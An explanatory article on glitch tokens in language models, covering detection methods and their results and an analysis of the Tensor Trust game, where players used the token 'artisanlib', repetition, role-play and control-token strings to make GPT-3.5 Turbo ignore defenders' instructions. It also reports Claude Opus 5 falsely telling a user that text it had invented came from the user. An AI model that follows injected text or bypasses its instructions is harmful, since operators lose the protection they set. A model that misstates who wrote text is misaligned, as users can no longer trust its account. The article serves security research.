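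The token " practition" has the number 17,629, far from " practitioners" (24,068) and " practitioner" (32,110). Its occurrences were probably divided between the two longer words, so neither was frequent enough to be merged into a single token straight away. A token can therefore be a leftover fragment even when its number is far from those of the longer tokens, although consecutive numbers are a good sign of one.

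*MUTANT* (2025) compares two ways of filling the last entries of a vocabulary, where many of these tokens are. It uses two tokenizers built from the same text and identical for the first 90% of their entries. One continues with ordinary merges, while the other fills the last 10% with sequences of several words. A small Llama model was trained with each tokenizer, with added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text. The model with ordinary merges had far more tokens whose embeddings resembled those of the dummies. This resemblance does not show that the model fails on those tokens, but it suggests that the method of merging matters as well as the choice of text.

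### Other explanations

Yedidia suspected that many failures come from the prompt as a whole. The token "innitus" nearly always follows a "t" to form "tinnitus", so a prompt with the token on its own is unlike anything in training. The update rule partly supports this idea. Training moves a token's output vector towards the hidden states at the positions where that token was correct, so the score for "innitus" rises after a "t" but may rise little after a quotation mark.

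But an unusual context is probably not enough by itself to stop a model from repeating a token. GPT-J copied all 100 nonsense strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's test, and those surely appeared in no training text. GPT-4 had no trouble with "blasphournemouth", which Yedidia made by joining a common beginning to a common ending. It had slight difficulty only in a passage where "blasphemes" was the likely word. Yedidia's idea works best for partial words. When ChatGPT turned "oralType" into "TemporalType", it had evidently identified the token, since the answer contains all of it, but it added the letters that usually come before it.

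Failures of spelling need a different explanation. A model receives a number for each token, not its letters, so it has to learn spellings indirectly. Watkins gave a GPT-3 model one example of a spelled-out word and tested it on about 60% of the vocabulary, and it spelled roughly 85% of those tokens correctly. One proposed explanation is that models learn spellings from seeing the same word as different tokens, because capitals, spaces and typing errors change how the tokenizer splits it. A name such as "edTextBox" appears in code in nearly the same form every time, so a model can see it often enough to copy it but still have little evidence about its letters.

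According to a rival theory, the model saw the names from r/counting many times, but they were so easy to predict that the corrections fell almost to zero, and weight decay then erased the embeddings. In *Understanding GPT tokenizers* (June 2023), Willison credited this theory to a Hacker News commenter and called it the best he had seen so far. But a token is easy to predict only if the model gives it a high probability, so the model must have learned to write it at least in that setting. The theory might explain why a model misreads " davidjl", but not why the model so rarely writes the token. It also fits poorly with OLMo, where the failing tokens were those that rarely occurred.

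Token frequency only partly explains which tokens a model cannot repeat. Li and colleagues found that two Llama2 models with the same tokenizer shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shared 65%. Under their broad definition, the count depends heavily on a model's general ability, so some of the difference has little to do with rare tokens. But Land and Bartolo's narrower test also gave very different totals for two Google models that share a vocabulary. They confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B. The smaller model may need more examples to learn a token, or the two may have been trained differently.

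### What is inference for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Outsiders do not have GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights or counts of how often each token occurred in training. They also do not know whether the model ties its embeddings or how OpenAI applied weight decay. Everything above about the vectors of unseen tokens is therefore an inference when applied to "artisanlib" or "useRal".

Evidence from other companies' models supports this inference. Several companies reused or extended cl100k_base, and tokens such as " ForCanBeConverted" were under-trained in several of their models. Each company chose its own training text, so a string that is under-trained in all of these models is probably rare in almost any collection of text. The tokenizer's rules can make a token rarer still. In cl100k_base, a token may begin with a punctuation mark, and "$PostalCodesNL" includes the dollar sign. The same name after a space becomes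 different tokens, so those occurrences don't train this one.

The wrong answers also give some clues about whether the model failed to read a token or to write it. GPT-3.5 repeated "APolynomial" as "A polynomial", but Yedidia found that it could spell the token correctly. It had evidently read the token well enough, so it probably failed in writing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's spelling of "PostalCodesNL" as "N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R" looks more like a failure to read. These are single observations, but they suggest that the tokens on Fell's list do not all fail for the same reason, and that a token the model cannot write may still carry some meaning in a prompt.

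## How are glitch tokens found at scale, and which models have them now?

The surest way to find glitch tokens is to ask the model about every token in its vocabulary, but this is slow. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exhaustive search of Google's small model Gemma-2b-it, which has 256,000 tokens, took almost 60 hours on a machine with two data-centre GPUs. Four methods published since 2024 save time by picking out suspicious tokens first and testing only those. All four examine the model's internals, which requires access to its weights, so they can't be used on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

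### Looking for untrained vectors

Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer by turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again. If the result differs from the original token, ordinary text cannot produce that token, and they set it aside as "unreachable". They also set aside tokens that hold only part of a character. Many tokenizers merge bytes rather than letters, and most Chinese characters take three bytes, so a merge can leave a fragment that cannot appear in a prompt by itself.

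They then score the remaining tokens, using the effects of training described in the previous section. If the model has separate input and output tables, the score is the length of the token's embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens, so the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. In a model with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo look at direction instead. They take tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders the developers left unused, and average their vectors to get a reference vector u. For every other token, with vector v, they compute the cosine distance

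1 − (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

where |v| is the length of v. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In the three-token training example above, "karp" never occurred, so its output vector can serve as u. The distance of "girl" from it is about 1.2 and that of "boat" about 1.7, while another unseen token would be close to 0.

Finally, Land and Bartolo ran their repetition test on the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 models they examined, usually making up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

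The 2% limit worked well for OLMo, but it was probably too low for some other models. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested inside the limit failed (83%), so there must have been many more failures just outside it.

The scores also depend on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the embeddings of unseen tokens did not shrink, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output vectors. For tied models, somebody has to choose the reference tokens by hand. The repetition test can also give wrong results. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it, which looks like a failure. A token can also pass the test's very repetitive prompts and still cause errors in normal use.

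### Clusters and internal activity

Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding table, and built a tool called GlitchHunter that uses this pattern to find them. It builds a graph that links each token to others with similar embeddings, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the graph into densely connected groups. GlitchHunter tests tokens from each group on the model, keeps the groups that look suspicious and repeats the process on those. On eight open models, it needed 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search and found, on average, 63% of all glitch tokens.

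Zhang and colleagues, whose team included several of GlitchHunter's developers, later measured its recall at only 26.52% on five models. The two studies used different models and probably different definitions, since Zhang and colleagues identified glitch tokens by repetition alone. Even so, GlitchHunter can miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones, because its search is likely to drop that group.

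GlitchProber, a tool built by Zhang and colleagues, examines two sets of values from a model's layers while the model processes a token. The first is attention patterns, which describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier position in the text. The second comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each position separately. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model from Meta, glitch tokens and normal tokens differed most in the later layers.

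The detector works as follows:

1. It picks a random 10% of the vocabulary and asks the model to repeat each token, labelling the token as normal or glitch by the result.
2. It records the attention and MLP values for these tokens in selected layers, and compresses them to 75 numbers per token with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps as much of the variation as possible.
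3. It trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for a boundary between two labelled groups.
4. It classifies the remaining 90% of the vocabulary, and asks the model to repeat each token classified as a glitch token. A token that the model repeats correctly goes back to the normal group.

GlitchProber took about an hour and a half per model, against almost 8 hours for GlitchHunter and 27 hours for exhaustive search. Part of the difference from exhaustive search comes from the set-up, because the exhaustive search also gave the model spelling and length tasks. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 100%, meaning that every token on GlitchProber's final list was a glitch token. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the last step removes every token that passes the test that defines the group. The recall was 64.47%, so it missed about a third. (The paper's abstract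 gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. But perfect precision and a recall of 64.47% give only 0.78, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to something else.)

### Searching for uncertainty

GlitchMiner starts from the model's output. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, assume that a model asked to repeat a glitch token will be unsure what to write. They measure this by the entropy of its prediction,

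H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and p is the probability of each possible next token. If the model gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is about 1.39.

Calculating this for every token would be another exhaustive search, so GlitchMiner estimates most of the values. It starts from one token, the pivot, and calculates the pivot's entropy and the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the pivot's embedding changed slightly. For each of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, it then estimates

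H(neighbour) ≈ H(pivot) + gradient · (neighbour's embedding − pivot's embedding)

Suppose the pivot's entropy is 1.0, the gradient is (2, −1) and a neighbour's embedding differs from the pivot's by (0.1, 0.05). The neighbour's estimated entropy is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.05, or 1.15. GlitchMiner measures the actual entropy of the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, and the one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next pivot. The estimate is accurate only for small differences between embeddings, so the search moves in small steps. Wu and colleagues found that detection became much worse without this restriction.

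A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in response to each of the three test prompts. The table shows how many glitch tokens each method found when allowed to pick 2,000 candidates. "Magikarp" is Land and Bartolo's method.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
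| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's lead over Magikarp is modest on average and depends heavily on the model. With only 1,000 picks, Magikarp was ahead on Llama-3.1 (664 to 568). Magikarp is also far simpler, since it only sorts tokens by a number already in the weights. GlitchHunter does badly in this comparison, but it groups tokens rather than ranking them, so a fixed number of picks may not suit it.

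GlitchMiner needs gradients as well as weights, and its assumption that glitch tokens produce high entropy does not always hold. When a model confidently writes one wrong word in place of a token, entropy is low, so the search may never reach that token. The scores count only the tokens found, so they do not show how often this happens. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

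### How much depends on the test

The count depends more on the test than on the search method, as shown by the results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo tested 639 tokens and confirmed 20, using their rule that the probability must stay below 1%. GlitchMiner, which required a token to fail three prompts, found 532 in the chat version. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) tested nearly every token in the chat version with one prompt each and counted 4,743 failures. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a slightly different prompt and counted 6,425.

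The last two counts are the most informative because both come from the same model at temperature 0. Fan and colleagues left out 229 tokens as unsuitable for testing, but that is too few to explain a difference of 1,682. Their prompt also supplied the beginning of the answer ("Here is the repeated string:"), while the typical prompt that Zhang and colleagues describe only asked the question. A model can fail the plain question by answering in an unexpected form. The model would probably repeat many of these thousands of tokens correctly if the request were clearer.

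### Testing whole vocabularies in 2026

Faster hardware has made exhaustive tests more practical. In the *GlitchPatch* paper of October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open models on repetition, spelling and length, using prompts from GlitchQuiz, a test that Tang, Qi and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). The table includes eight of the models and leaves out two older Qwen models with similar results.

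| Model | Vocabulary | Failed repetition | Failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.15%) | 22,026 (17.17%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.84%) | 15,878 (12.38%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.29%) | 36,045 (13.75%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (8.95%) | 48,287 (18.42%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.80%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.88%) | 20,444 (13.20%) |
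| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 (8.61%) | 20,426 (15.80%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.56%) | 6,240 (19.50%) |

These rates are far above the 0.175% that Fell found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of the gap is due to the broad definition, because between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the length task.

Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length task mostly reflect problems with particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes. But a model could easily count the letters of short, common words and struggle with long ones. The two Llama models also suggest that general ability matters. They share a tokenizer, but the larger model failed repetition on 14% fewer tokens, while the number of tokens that failed only the length task fell by more than half.

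Even on repetition alone, Tang and colleagues' rates are about 40 to 55 times Fell's. They required the reply to match the token byte for byte, so dropping a space at the start would count as a failure, whereas Fell ignored spaces and line breaks. Tang and colleagues also included tokens made of symbols and parts of characters, most of which earlier searches had left out. Fell retested every suspicious token.

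A stricter test would almost certainly give much lower numbers. Under Land and Bartolo's 1% rule, only 0.4% of OLMo's tokens failed. OLMo is a different model, but the comparison suggests that the models can repeat most of the tokens in the table under favourable conditions.

Glitch tokens may still cause trouble in less favourable conditions. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and gave the models three more realistic tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in program code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. Some of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model may not know an obscure name.

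The Qwen models were also tested with their reasoning mode off. With it on, a model can work through a word letter by letter before answering, so the figures may overstate how often users of these models would see errors in spelling or length.

### What changed with OpenAI's new tokenizer

For closed models, researchers have to find candidates in some other way and then rely on the model's replies. Land and Bartolo did this for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, using a tokenizer that the company had published for Claude 2. They looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because such leftover fragments are often under-trained. Some candidates caused failures in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new tokenizer.

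OpenAI also changed its tokenizer in 2024. GPT-4o uses o200k_base, which has about 200,000 tokens, instead of cl100k_base. A string from Fell's list can be a glitch token in the newer models only if it is also a single token in the new vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o had problem tokens of its own. One was the character 頃, which appeared to make the model end its message. Others seemed to come from Chinese advertisements, including " 天天中彩票APP", which roughly means "win the lottery every day app".

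In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. The *gpt-oss* model card describes their tokenizer as o200k_base with some extra tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. The public weights let outsiders inspect embeddings for almost the same vocabulary that OpenAI's closed models use. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) uses these embeddings to find glitch tokens in GPT-5.

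When GPT-5 was asked to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it instead wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". If that translation is right, GPT-5 roughly understood the token but could not write it. This is only one reply, but it fits the earlier evidence that some tokens are harder to write than to read.

Finke also looked at Chinese tokens with unusually long embeddings, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked GPT-5 four times to translate each token and name its language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 and wrong all four times for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, was always right, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. Finke did not ask the models to repeat the tokens, so the 19 may not all be glitch tokens in the narrow sense.

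These embeddings were long, which is odd because Land and Bartolo's method looks for short ones and would have missed them. Finke had no firm explanation. One reader objected that many things affect an embedding's length, and that conclusions about weight decay require knowing how OpenAI applied it and whether the model ties its embeddings. The direct tests of GPT-5 do not depend on embedding length. Finke also found that the models were more likely to recognise tokens that appear in more files on GitHub, as expected if the failures come from rarity in the training text.

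The new tokens come from sources similar to those of the old ones. Several are default usernames from the Japanese forum 2channel, much as the GPT-2 vocabulary contained names from r/counting. "CHKERRQ", a C function name, was unspeakable for GPT-4o mini. The larger vocabulary evidently introduced new glitch tokens, with more of them in languages other than English.

### Reports on other recent models

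Large models can still have glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues give examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, a 685-billion-parameter Chinese model from March 2025. When asked to repeat "Azalera", it wrote "saysay", and for "ennettuna" it wrote "abcabcabcabc". Both failures fit the narrow definition of a glitch token. The model also spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". That token is probably the end of "Beispiele", German for "examples". If so, the model had learned the token's meaning but not its letters.

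The evidence that GPT-6 has glitch tokens is much weaker. Tang and colleagues name it among the models that have them and cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, whose title describes an "infinite token repetition loop". ChatGPT sometimes got stuck in a loop on the unspeakable tokens in Fell's list, but models also get stuck in loops for other reasons. To show that GPT-6 has a glitch token, someone would have to identify the token and show that the model fails to repeat it.

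Tang and colleagues also name Claude Opus 5, but the report they cite, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes a different fault. When a message referred to text "below" but ended in a dash with no such text, Claude wrote what looked like the rest of the user's message instead of replying. When asked about the added text, Claude claimed that the user had sent it. Hruss concluded that the model was treating the prompt as incomplete and filling in the rest.

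Readers had mixed success in reproducing this. One saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API. One could reproduce it only after switching to a different dash. A single space made a similar difference with "TheNitrome", but here the model cannot have been short of examples, because dashes and ordinary English words are among the most common tokens in any training text.

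*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports 649 trials with punctuation, prompted by users who had noticed that a row of spaced hyphens had a similar effect. Some of the replies those users had posted began with a colon in the middle of a clause, as though Claude were finishing somebody else's sentence. One user suggested that the model had not recognised the end of the user's turn. If so, the fault is in how Claude Opus 5 handles the structure of a conversation. Neither report identifies a token that the model cannot repeat.

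## What happened when players attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo with a glitch token?

The main evidence that a glitch token can help an attacker comes from Tensor Trust, an online game that Toyer and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Harvard built to study prompt injection. Players tried to break into each other's accounts, and a few weeks after the launch many of them began adding "artisanlib" to their attacks. The researchers report that the token often made GPT-3.5 Turbo disregard a defender's instructions. They observed this during play, and no published experiment appears to compare the same attack with and without the token.

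### How the game works

Each player has an account with imaginary money and protects it with a defence, which consists of an opening text, a secret access code and a closing text. The game puts the code between the two texts, sends all three to a language model, and accepts the defence only if the model answers "access granted". This requirement prevents defenders from winning by making the model refuse everything, which would be useless in a real application. In one example, the opening text introduces user input, and the access code is the word "please" between two sparkle emojis. The closing text is an instruction to grant access for exactly that code and deny it for any other input.

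An attacker chooses another account and writes text, which the game inserts where the access code would go. The attacker sees only the model's reply, not the defence or the code. The attack succeeds if the whole reply is "access granted", ignoring capitals and any punctuation around the phrase, so a reply that grants access and then offers further help fails. A successful attacker takes up to 10% of the defender's money, while a failed attack earns the defender a small reward.

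Players can break in by hijacking, which makes the model say "access granted" without the code, or by extraction, which reveals the code so the attacker can enter it. Extraction works because many players wrote the code into their own instructions, as in the example above.

The game ran GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 snapshot at temperature 0 and limited attacks to 500 tokens. It sent the opening text as a system message, and the attack and closing text as separate user messages. The system message gave little extra protection. Toyer and colleagues tried five combinations of system and user messages on 100 hijacking attacks, taken from a set they had already selected because the attacks worked. Between 69% and 81% succeeded, depending on the combination, though with only 100 attacks some of that difference could be chance.

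Soon after the launch, the strongest players were reusing the same attacks on poorly defended accounts, so Toyer and colleagues introduced three ranks based on account balance. An attack on a lower-ranked account had to obey a restriction, such as using no vowels or only standard English words. Both rules exclude "artisanlib", so high-ranked players could not use the token against some of the easier targets.

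### The released records

Toyer and colleagues released 563,349 attack records and 118,377 defences. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all the attack records, which run from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024. About a quarter were tests that players ran against their own defences (96,379) or trials in a practice area (51,326). The remaining 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of these succeeded.

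Toyer and colleagues studied attack strategies in only about the first 127,000 attacks. All of these ran against GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the game did not yet offer its other two models, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Google's PaLM 2. Their findings about how players used artisanlib therefore come from a single snapshot of one model.

### The artisanlib attack

Toyer and colleagues credit Fell's list with first drawing attention to "artisanlib". They do not explain why players chose this token, or whether anyone tried the other 37 unspeakable tokens. So even if "artisanlib" helped attackers, other glitch tokens may not have the same effect.

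Toyer and colleagues report that adding the token often made the model ignore the text before or after the attack, or undermined the defender's instructions in some other way. Ignoring either text would help the attacker, because the opening text usually sets the rule for granting access, and the closing text often repeats the rule or warns the model not to obey the attacker. The paper gives no figures for the size of the effect.

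Their sample attack from the artisanlib group is the token five times in a row, with no spaces and no other text. It contains no request, so any instruction the model followed must have come from the defence. A defence normally contains the words "access granted" and a condition for saying them, so a model that failed to apply the condition might output the words. It might also reveal the code while commenting on the odd input. Toyer and colleagues do not print the model's reply, so it is unclear which of these happened, if either.

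### How it spread

Toyer and colleagues tracked the most common strategies over nine weeks. At first, most players asked or ordered the model to reveal its prompt or grant access. Later they used a role-play in which the model became a "sentient door" with a new access code. By the end, they had switched to artisanlib.

Players could easily copy attacks because each account had a history of the attacks made against it, with the full text of each one, the model's reply and whether it had succeeded. Toyer and colleagues wanted players to use this history to repair their defences, but also expected them to reuse the attacks that had worked.

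Chen and colleagues measured how often players copied attacks used against them. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used the same text against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.72% when the attack failed. Most of the copying happened within a day, and the longest chain ran through seven successive targets.

These figures cover all attacks, and Chen and colleagues did not give separate figures for those that used artisanlib. The token probably spread in the same way, although players could also exchange tips on the game's Discord server.

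### Trouble with the end-of-message marker

Players also discovered a different kind of failure, caused by the written form of the special token that ends each message. Anyone can type this string. Toyer and colleagues report that when a prompt asked the model to write it, OpenAI's API often returned an error partway through the reply. A defender could use this error to block an attack.

OpenAI's interface should not allow users to enter the special token, so the model should have received what players typed as ordinary characters. Toyer and colleagues suspect that some part of OpenAI's serving software reacted to the string anyway. They conclude that protection against prompt injection depends on both the model and the software around it.

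The string stands for a special token, not a glitch token, but the symptom resembles the "useRal" crash of January 2024. An error message alone is therefore not enough to identify a glitch token.

Some attackers began their attacks with the written form of the marker that opens a message, apparently to make the model treat the defender's text as unrelated to what followed. Control tokens still cause difficulties for researchers who use the game's data. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which tests a protection against prompt injection on Tensor Trust attacks, mentions an access code that is a chat control token and cannot pass through any chat template as data.

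### Counting the strategies

To identify common strategies, Toyer and colleagues collected 3,912 different attack texts that had apparently worked. Of these, 1,586 were suspected hijacks. Players had tried each of them on more than one account and broken into at least one. The other 2,326 were suspected extractions, in which the model's reply contained the access code or the attacker entered the code immediately afterwards.

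Toyer and colleagues sorted the texts with Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together. LDA treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each text as a mixture of topics. Many attacks contained long runs of symbols, so they trained a separate tokenizer on the attacks and used its tokens in place of words. They counted a text as belonging to a topic only if that topic's probability in the text exceeded 0.5.

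This produced 41 topics. Toyer and colleagues read ten random attacks from each, dropped the topics without a clear strategy and merged similar ones, which left 16 strategies. The table shows five of them.

| Strategy | Attacks | Share of the 3,912 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask or order the model directly | 374 | 9.6% |
| Begin with the same characters repeated many times | 304 | 7.8% |
| Make the model begin its reply with a set phrase | 221 | 5.6% |
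| Sentient door | 109 | 2.8% |
| artisanlib | 83 | 2.1% |

The counts for all 16 strategies add up to 1,839, so more than half of the successful texts don't belong to any named group. Toyer and colleagues call the frequencies very rough estimates.

The figure of 83 artisanlib attacks is probably too low, because it counts only those in which artisanlib was the main component. If LDA attributes 60% of a text to repeated characters, 35% to role-play and 5% to artisanlib, the text counts only towards repeated characters, although it contains the glitch token. A simple search of the records for the string would surely find more attacks.

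The 2.1% share may understate how widely the attack spread, because each of the 3,912 distinct texts counts once, no matter how many players copied it. The texts also cover the weeks before players took up the token. The weekly chart may measure something different, since Toyer and colleagues do not specify whether it includes failed attacks.

### Why 2.1% is not a success rate

The 2.1% is the share of successful texts that belong to the artisanlib group. We can't calculate from it how often attacks with the token succeeded, because that also depends on how often players tried them. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100,000 attacks and 4,000 successes.

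| Case | Attacks with the token | Successes | Success rate | Success rate without the token | Token's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token helps | 200 | 80 | 40% | 3.9% | 2% |
| It makes no difference | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| It gets in the way | 20,000 | 80 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 2% |

The token accounts for 2% of the successes in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires the number of failed attacks that used the token.

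The real figures are even less like a success rate because they count texts, not attempts. A hijacking text that broke into one account and failed against 99 others would be listed just like one that worked every time.

The released records include failed attacks, so anyone could calculate the success rate of attacks containing "artisanlib". Neither Toyer and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues published this rate. It would be useful, but it would not be enough to show that the token caused the successes.

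### Did the token make the difference?

The players' behaviour is some evidence that the glitch token had an effect. They were competing for imaginary money and could test an attack on their own defence or in the practice area before using it, so it would be surprising if so many of them had switched to a trick that did nothing. Toyer and colleagues, who had access to the model's replies, also describe a type of failure in which the model ignored part of the prompt.

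But a useless token could also have become popular. Adding artisanlib to an attack uses only a few of the 500 tokens allowed, so players had little reason to remove it once it was there. Players could see from the attack history that a text had worked but not which part was responsible, so anyone who copied a successful text could have copied a useless token with it.

Repetition is another possible explanation. The sample attack contains the token five times, and repeated text was already an effective trick. In an early post about the game, Toyer and colleagues listed padding an attack with meaningless, repetitive text as a notable strategy, but did not mention glitch tokens. Lines of brackets or of the letter "ö" later became popular for the same purpose. An ordinary word repeated five times might have worked as well as artisanlib.

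Players also combined strategies. One attack in Toyer and colleagues' paper begins with a block of repeated brackets, then declares the earlier instructions out of date, and ends with a spy story in which granting access saves humanity. The attack does not contain artisanlib, but if a player had added the token and the attack had worked, nobody could have told from the result which of the four ingredients mattered.

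Comparing success rates in the records would not solve the problem, because attacks with the token probably differ from the rest in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that when players used a text they had previously received from someone else, it succeeded 16.4% of the time. Texts that nobody had used before succeeded 4.1% of the time. Suppose, to invent some proportions, that 60% of artisanlib attacks were copies of this kind and the rest were new, while only 10% of other attacks were copies. Then the expected success rates would be

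0.6 × 16.4% + 0.4 × 4.1% = 11.5% with the token

0.1 × 16.4% + 0.9 × 4.1% = 5.3% without it

Attacks with artisanlib would succeed more than twice as often, even if the token did nothing.

Other differences could hide a real effect. The rank restrictions stopped players from using the token against some weak accounts, so they may have used it against stronger defences than average. Defenders also adapted. Among players who returned to the game within a week of a break-in, 78% had changed their defence by the end of that week. After such a change, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against others. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on when players used it.

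Even a player's own successive attempts can be misleading evidence of whether the token helped. Players tended to revise an attack until it worked and then stop, and the game locked a breached account for up to an hour. Chen and colleagues counted 5,573 cases in which an attacker received a reply that began with "access granted" but contained further words, and then broke into the same account within the hour. In all but 22 of these cases, the successful attack used a different text. If the last change before a success was to add artisanlib, the token seems to have caused the success, and the player has no reason to try the new version without it.

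Toyer and colleagues did include a suitable control in another experiment. They adapted three attacks from the game to make ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard tell a joke about Kim Jong Un, which the chatbots normally refused to do. As the control, they put the same request after an irrelevant passage from a bicycle review. Across ten wordings of the request, one attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than the bicycle review. None of the three attacks used artisanlib, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about the token, but it shows that an attack that looks clever can work no better than irrelevant text.

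### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would send the same attack to the same defences and change only the token. It could use 200 defences that players wrote before artisanlib became popular, so that none is designed to resist it. The attack should be an ordinary one that nobody selected for working well with the token.

Each defence would then receive three versions of the attack: the attack alone, the attack after five copies of artisanlib, and the attack after five copies of a control string. The control string should be a single token that the model can repeat without trouble, so that both additions have the same length and the same amount of repetition. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

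| Version | Defences broken, of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 48 | 24% |
| With the control string | 60 | 30% |
| With artisanlib | 84 | 42% |

The last row is 18 percentage points higher than the first. Of those points, 12 depend on artisanlib, and the control string adds the other 6 by itself.

Every defence receives all three versions, so the last two rows can be compared defence by defence. Suppose the control string and artisanlib both succeed against 50 defences and both fail against 106. These 156 defences do not help to determine which works better. Of the other 44, artisanlib alone breaks 34 and the control string alone breaks 10. If neither had an advantage, each of the 44 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur about once in 2,600 tries, so chance would be a poor explanation for it.

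Testing one attack with one pair of strings would still be narrow. A better test would use several attacks, glitch tokens and control strings, since one control might be unusually weak. It would also vary the number of copies, from one to perhaps fifty. If artisanlib works better than the control only when repeated, the effect must involve repetition as well as the token.

The tester should also check how the tokenizer splits each attack, because a preceding space or a neighbouring letter can mean that the prompt contains the string "artisanlib" but not the glitch token. An attack with the same letters split into several ordinary tokens could serve as a second control. If it works just as well, the glitch token is not the cause.

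The claim that the model ignores part of the prompt needs a separate test. One could run the control version of the attack with the opening text deleted. If artisanlib makes the model ignore the opening text, the reply to the full prompt with the token should usually resemble the reply to this shortened control. Repeating the test with the closing text deleted instead would show which part the model ignores. Each prompt should be run several times, because the game's model was not fully consistent even at temperature 0. Toyer and colleagues mention that attackers sometimes had to enter a correct access code more than once.

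Outsiders cannot run this test on the model that the players attacked, because the June snapshot has been shut down, but they can run a rougher one on the released records. These may include cases in which a player sent almost the same text to the same defence twice, once with artisanlib and once without it. Players usually stopped after a success, so the first attempt in most of these pairs will be a failure. One could compare how often a failure turned into a success when the player added the token, removed it, or added some other word. The players chose when to make each change, so the result would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but it would be the first direct comparison for this token.

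## Why would a glitch token make a model ignore its instructions?

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3.5 Turbo while it processed a prompt, so every answer to this question is a hypothesis. The support comes from open models and from GPT-3.5's replies to other strange inputs. There are three main candidates:

- The glitch token disturbs the computation. Its untrained embedding is unlike anything the model learned to process, so the model makes poor use of the rest of the prompt.
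- The model takes the token for a break or an ending, and treats the text before it as unrelated to the text after it.
- Repetition does the work. Any long run of strange or repeated text would have the same effect, and the glitch token adds little.

None of these has to explain very much, because it was easy to turn GPT-3.5 Turbo against its instructions even without a glitch token.

### Weakly protected instructions

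The evidence comes from the test in which Toyer and colleagues varied the system and user messages. The table gives the hijacking robustness rate (the share of hijacking attacks that failed) for each arrangement. The game used the arrangement in the first row.

| Opening text | Attack | Closing text | Hijacking robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | User | User | 25% |
| System | User | System | 22% |
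| User | System | User | 28% |
| User | User | User | 31% |
| System | System | System | 19% |

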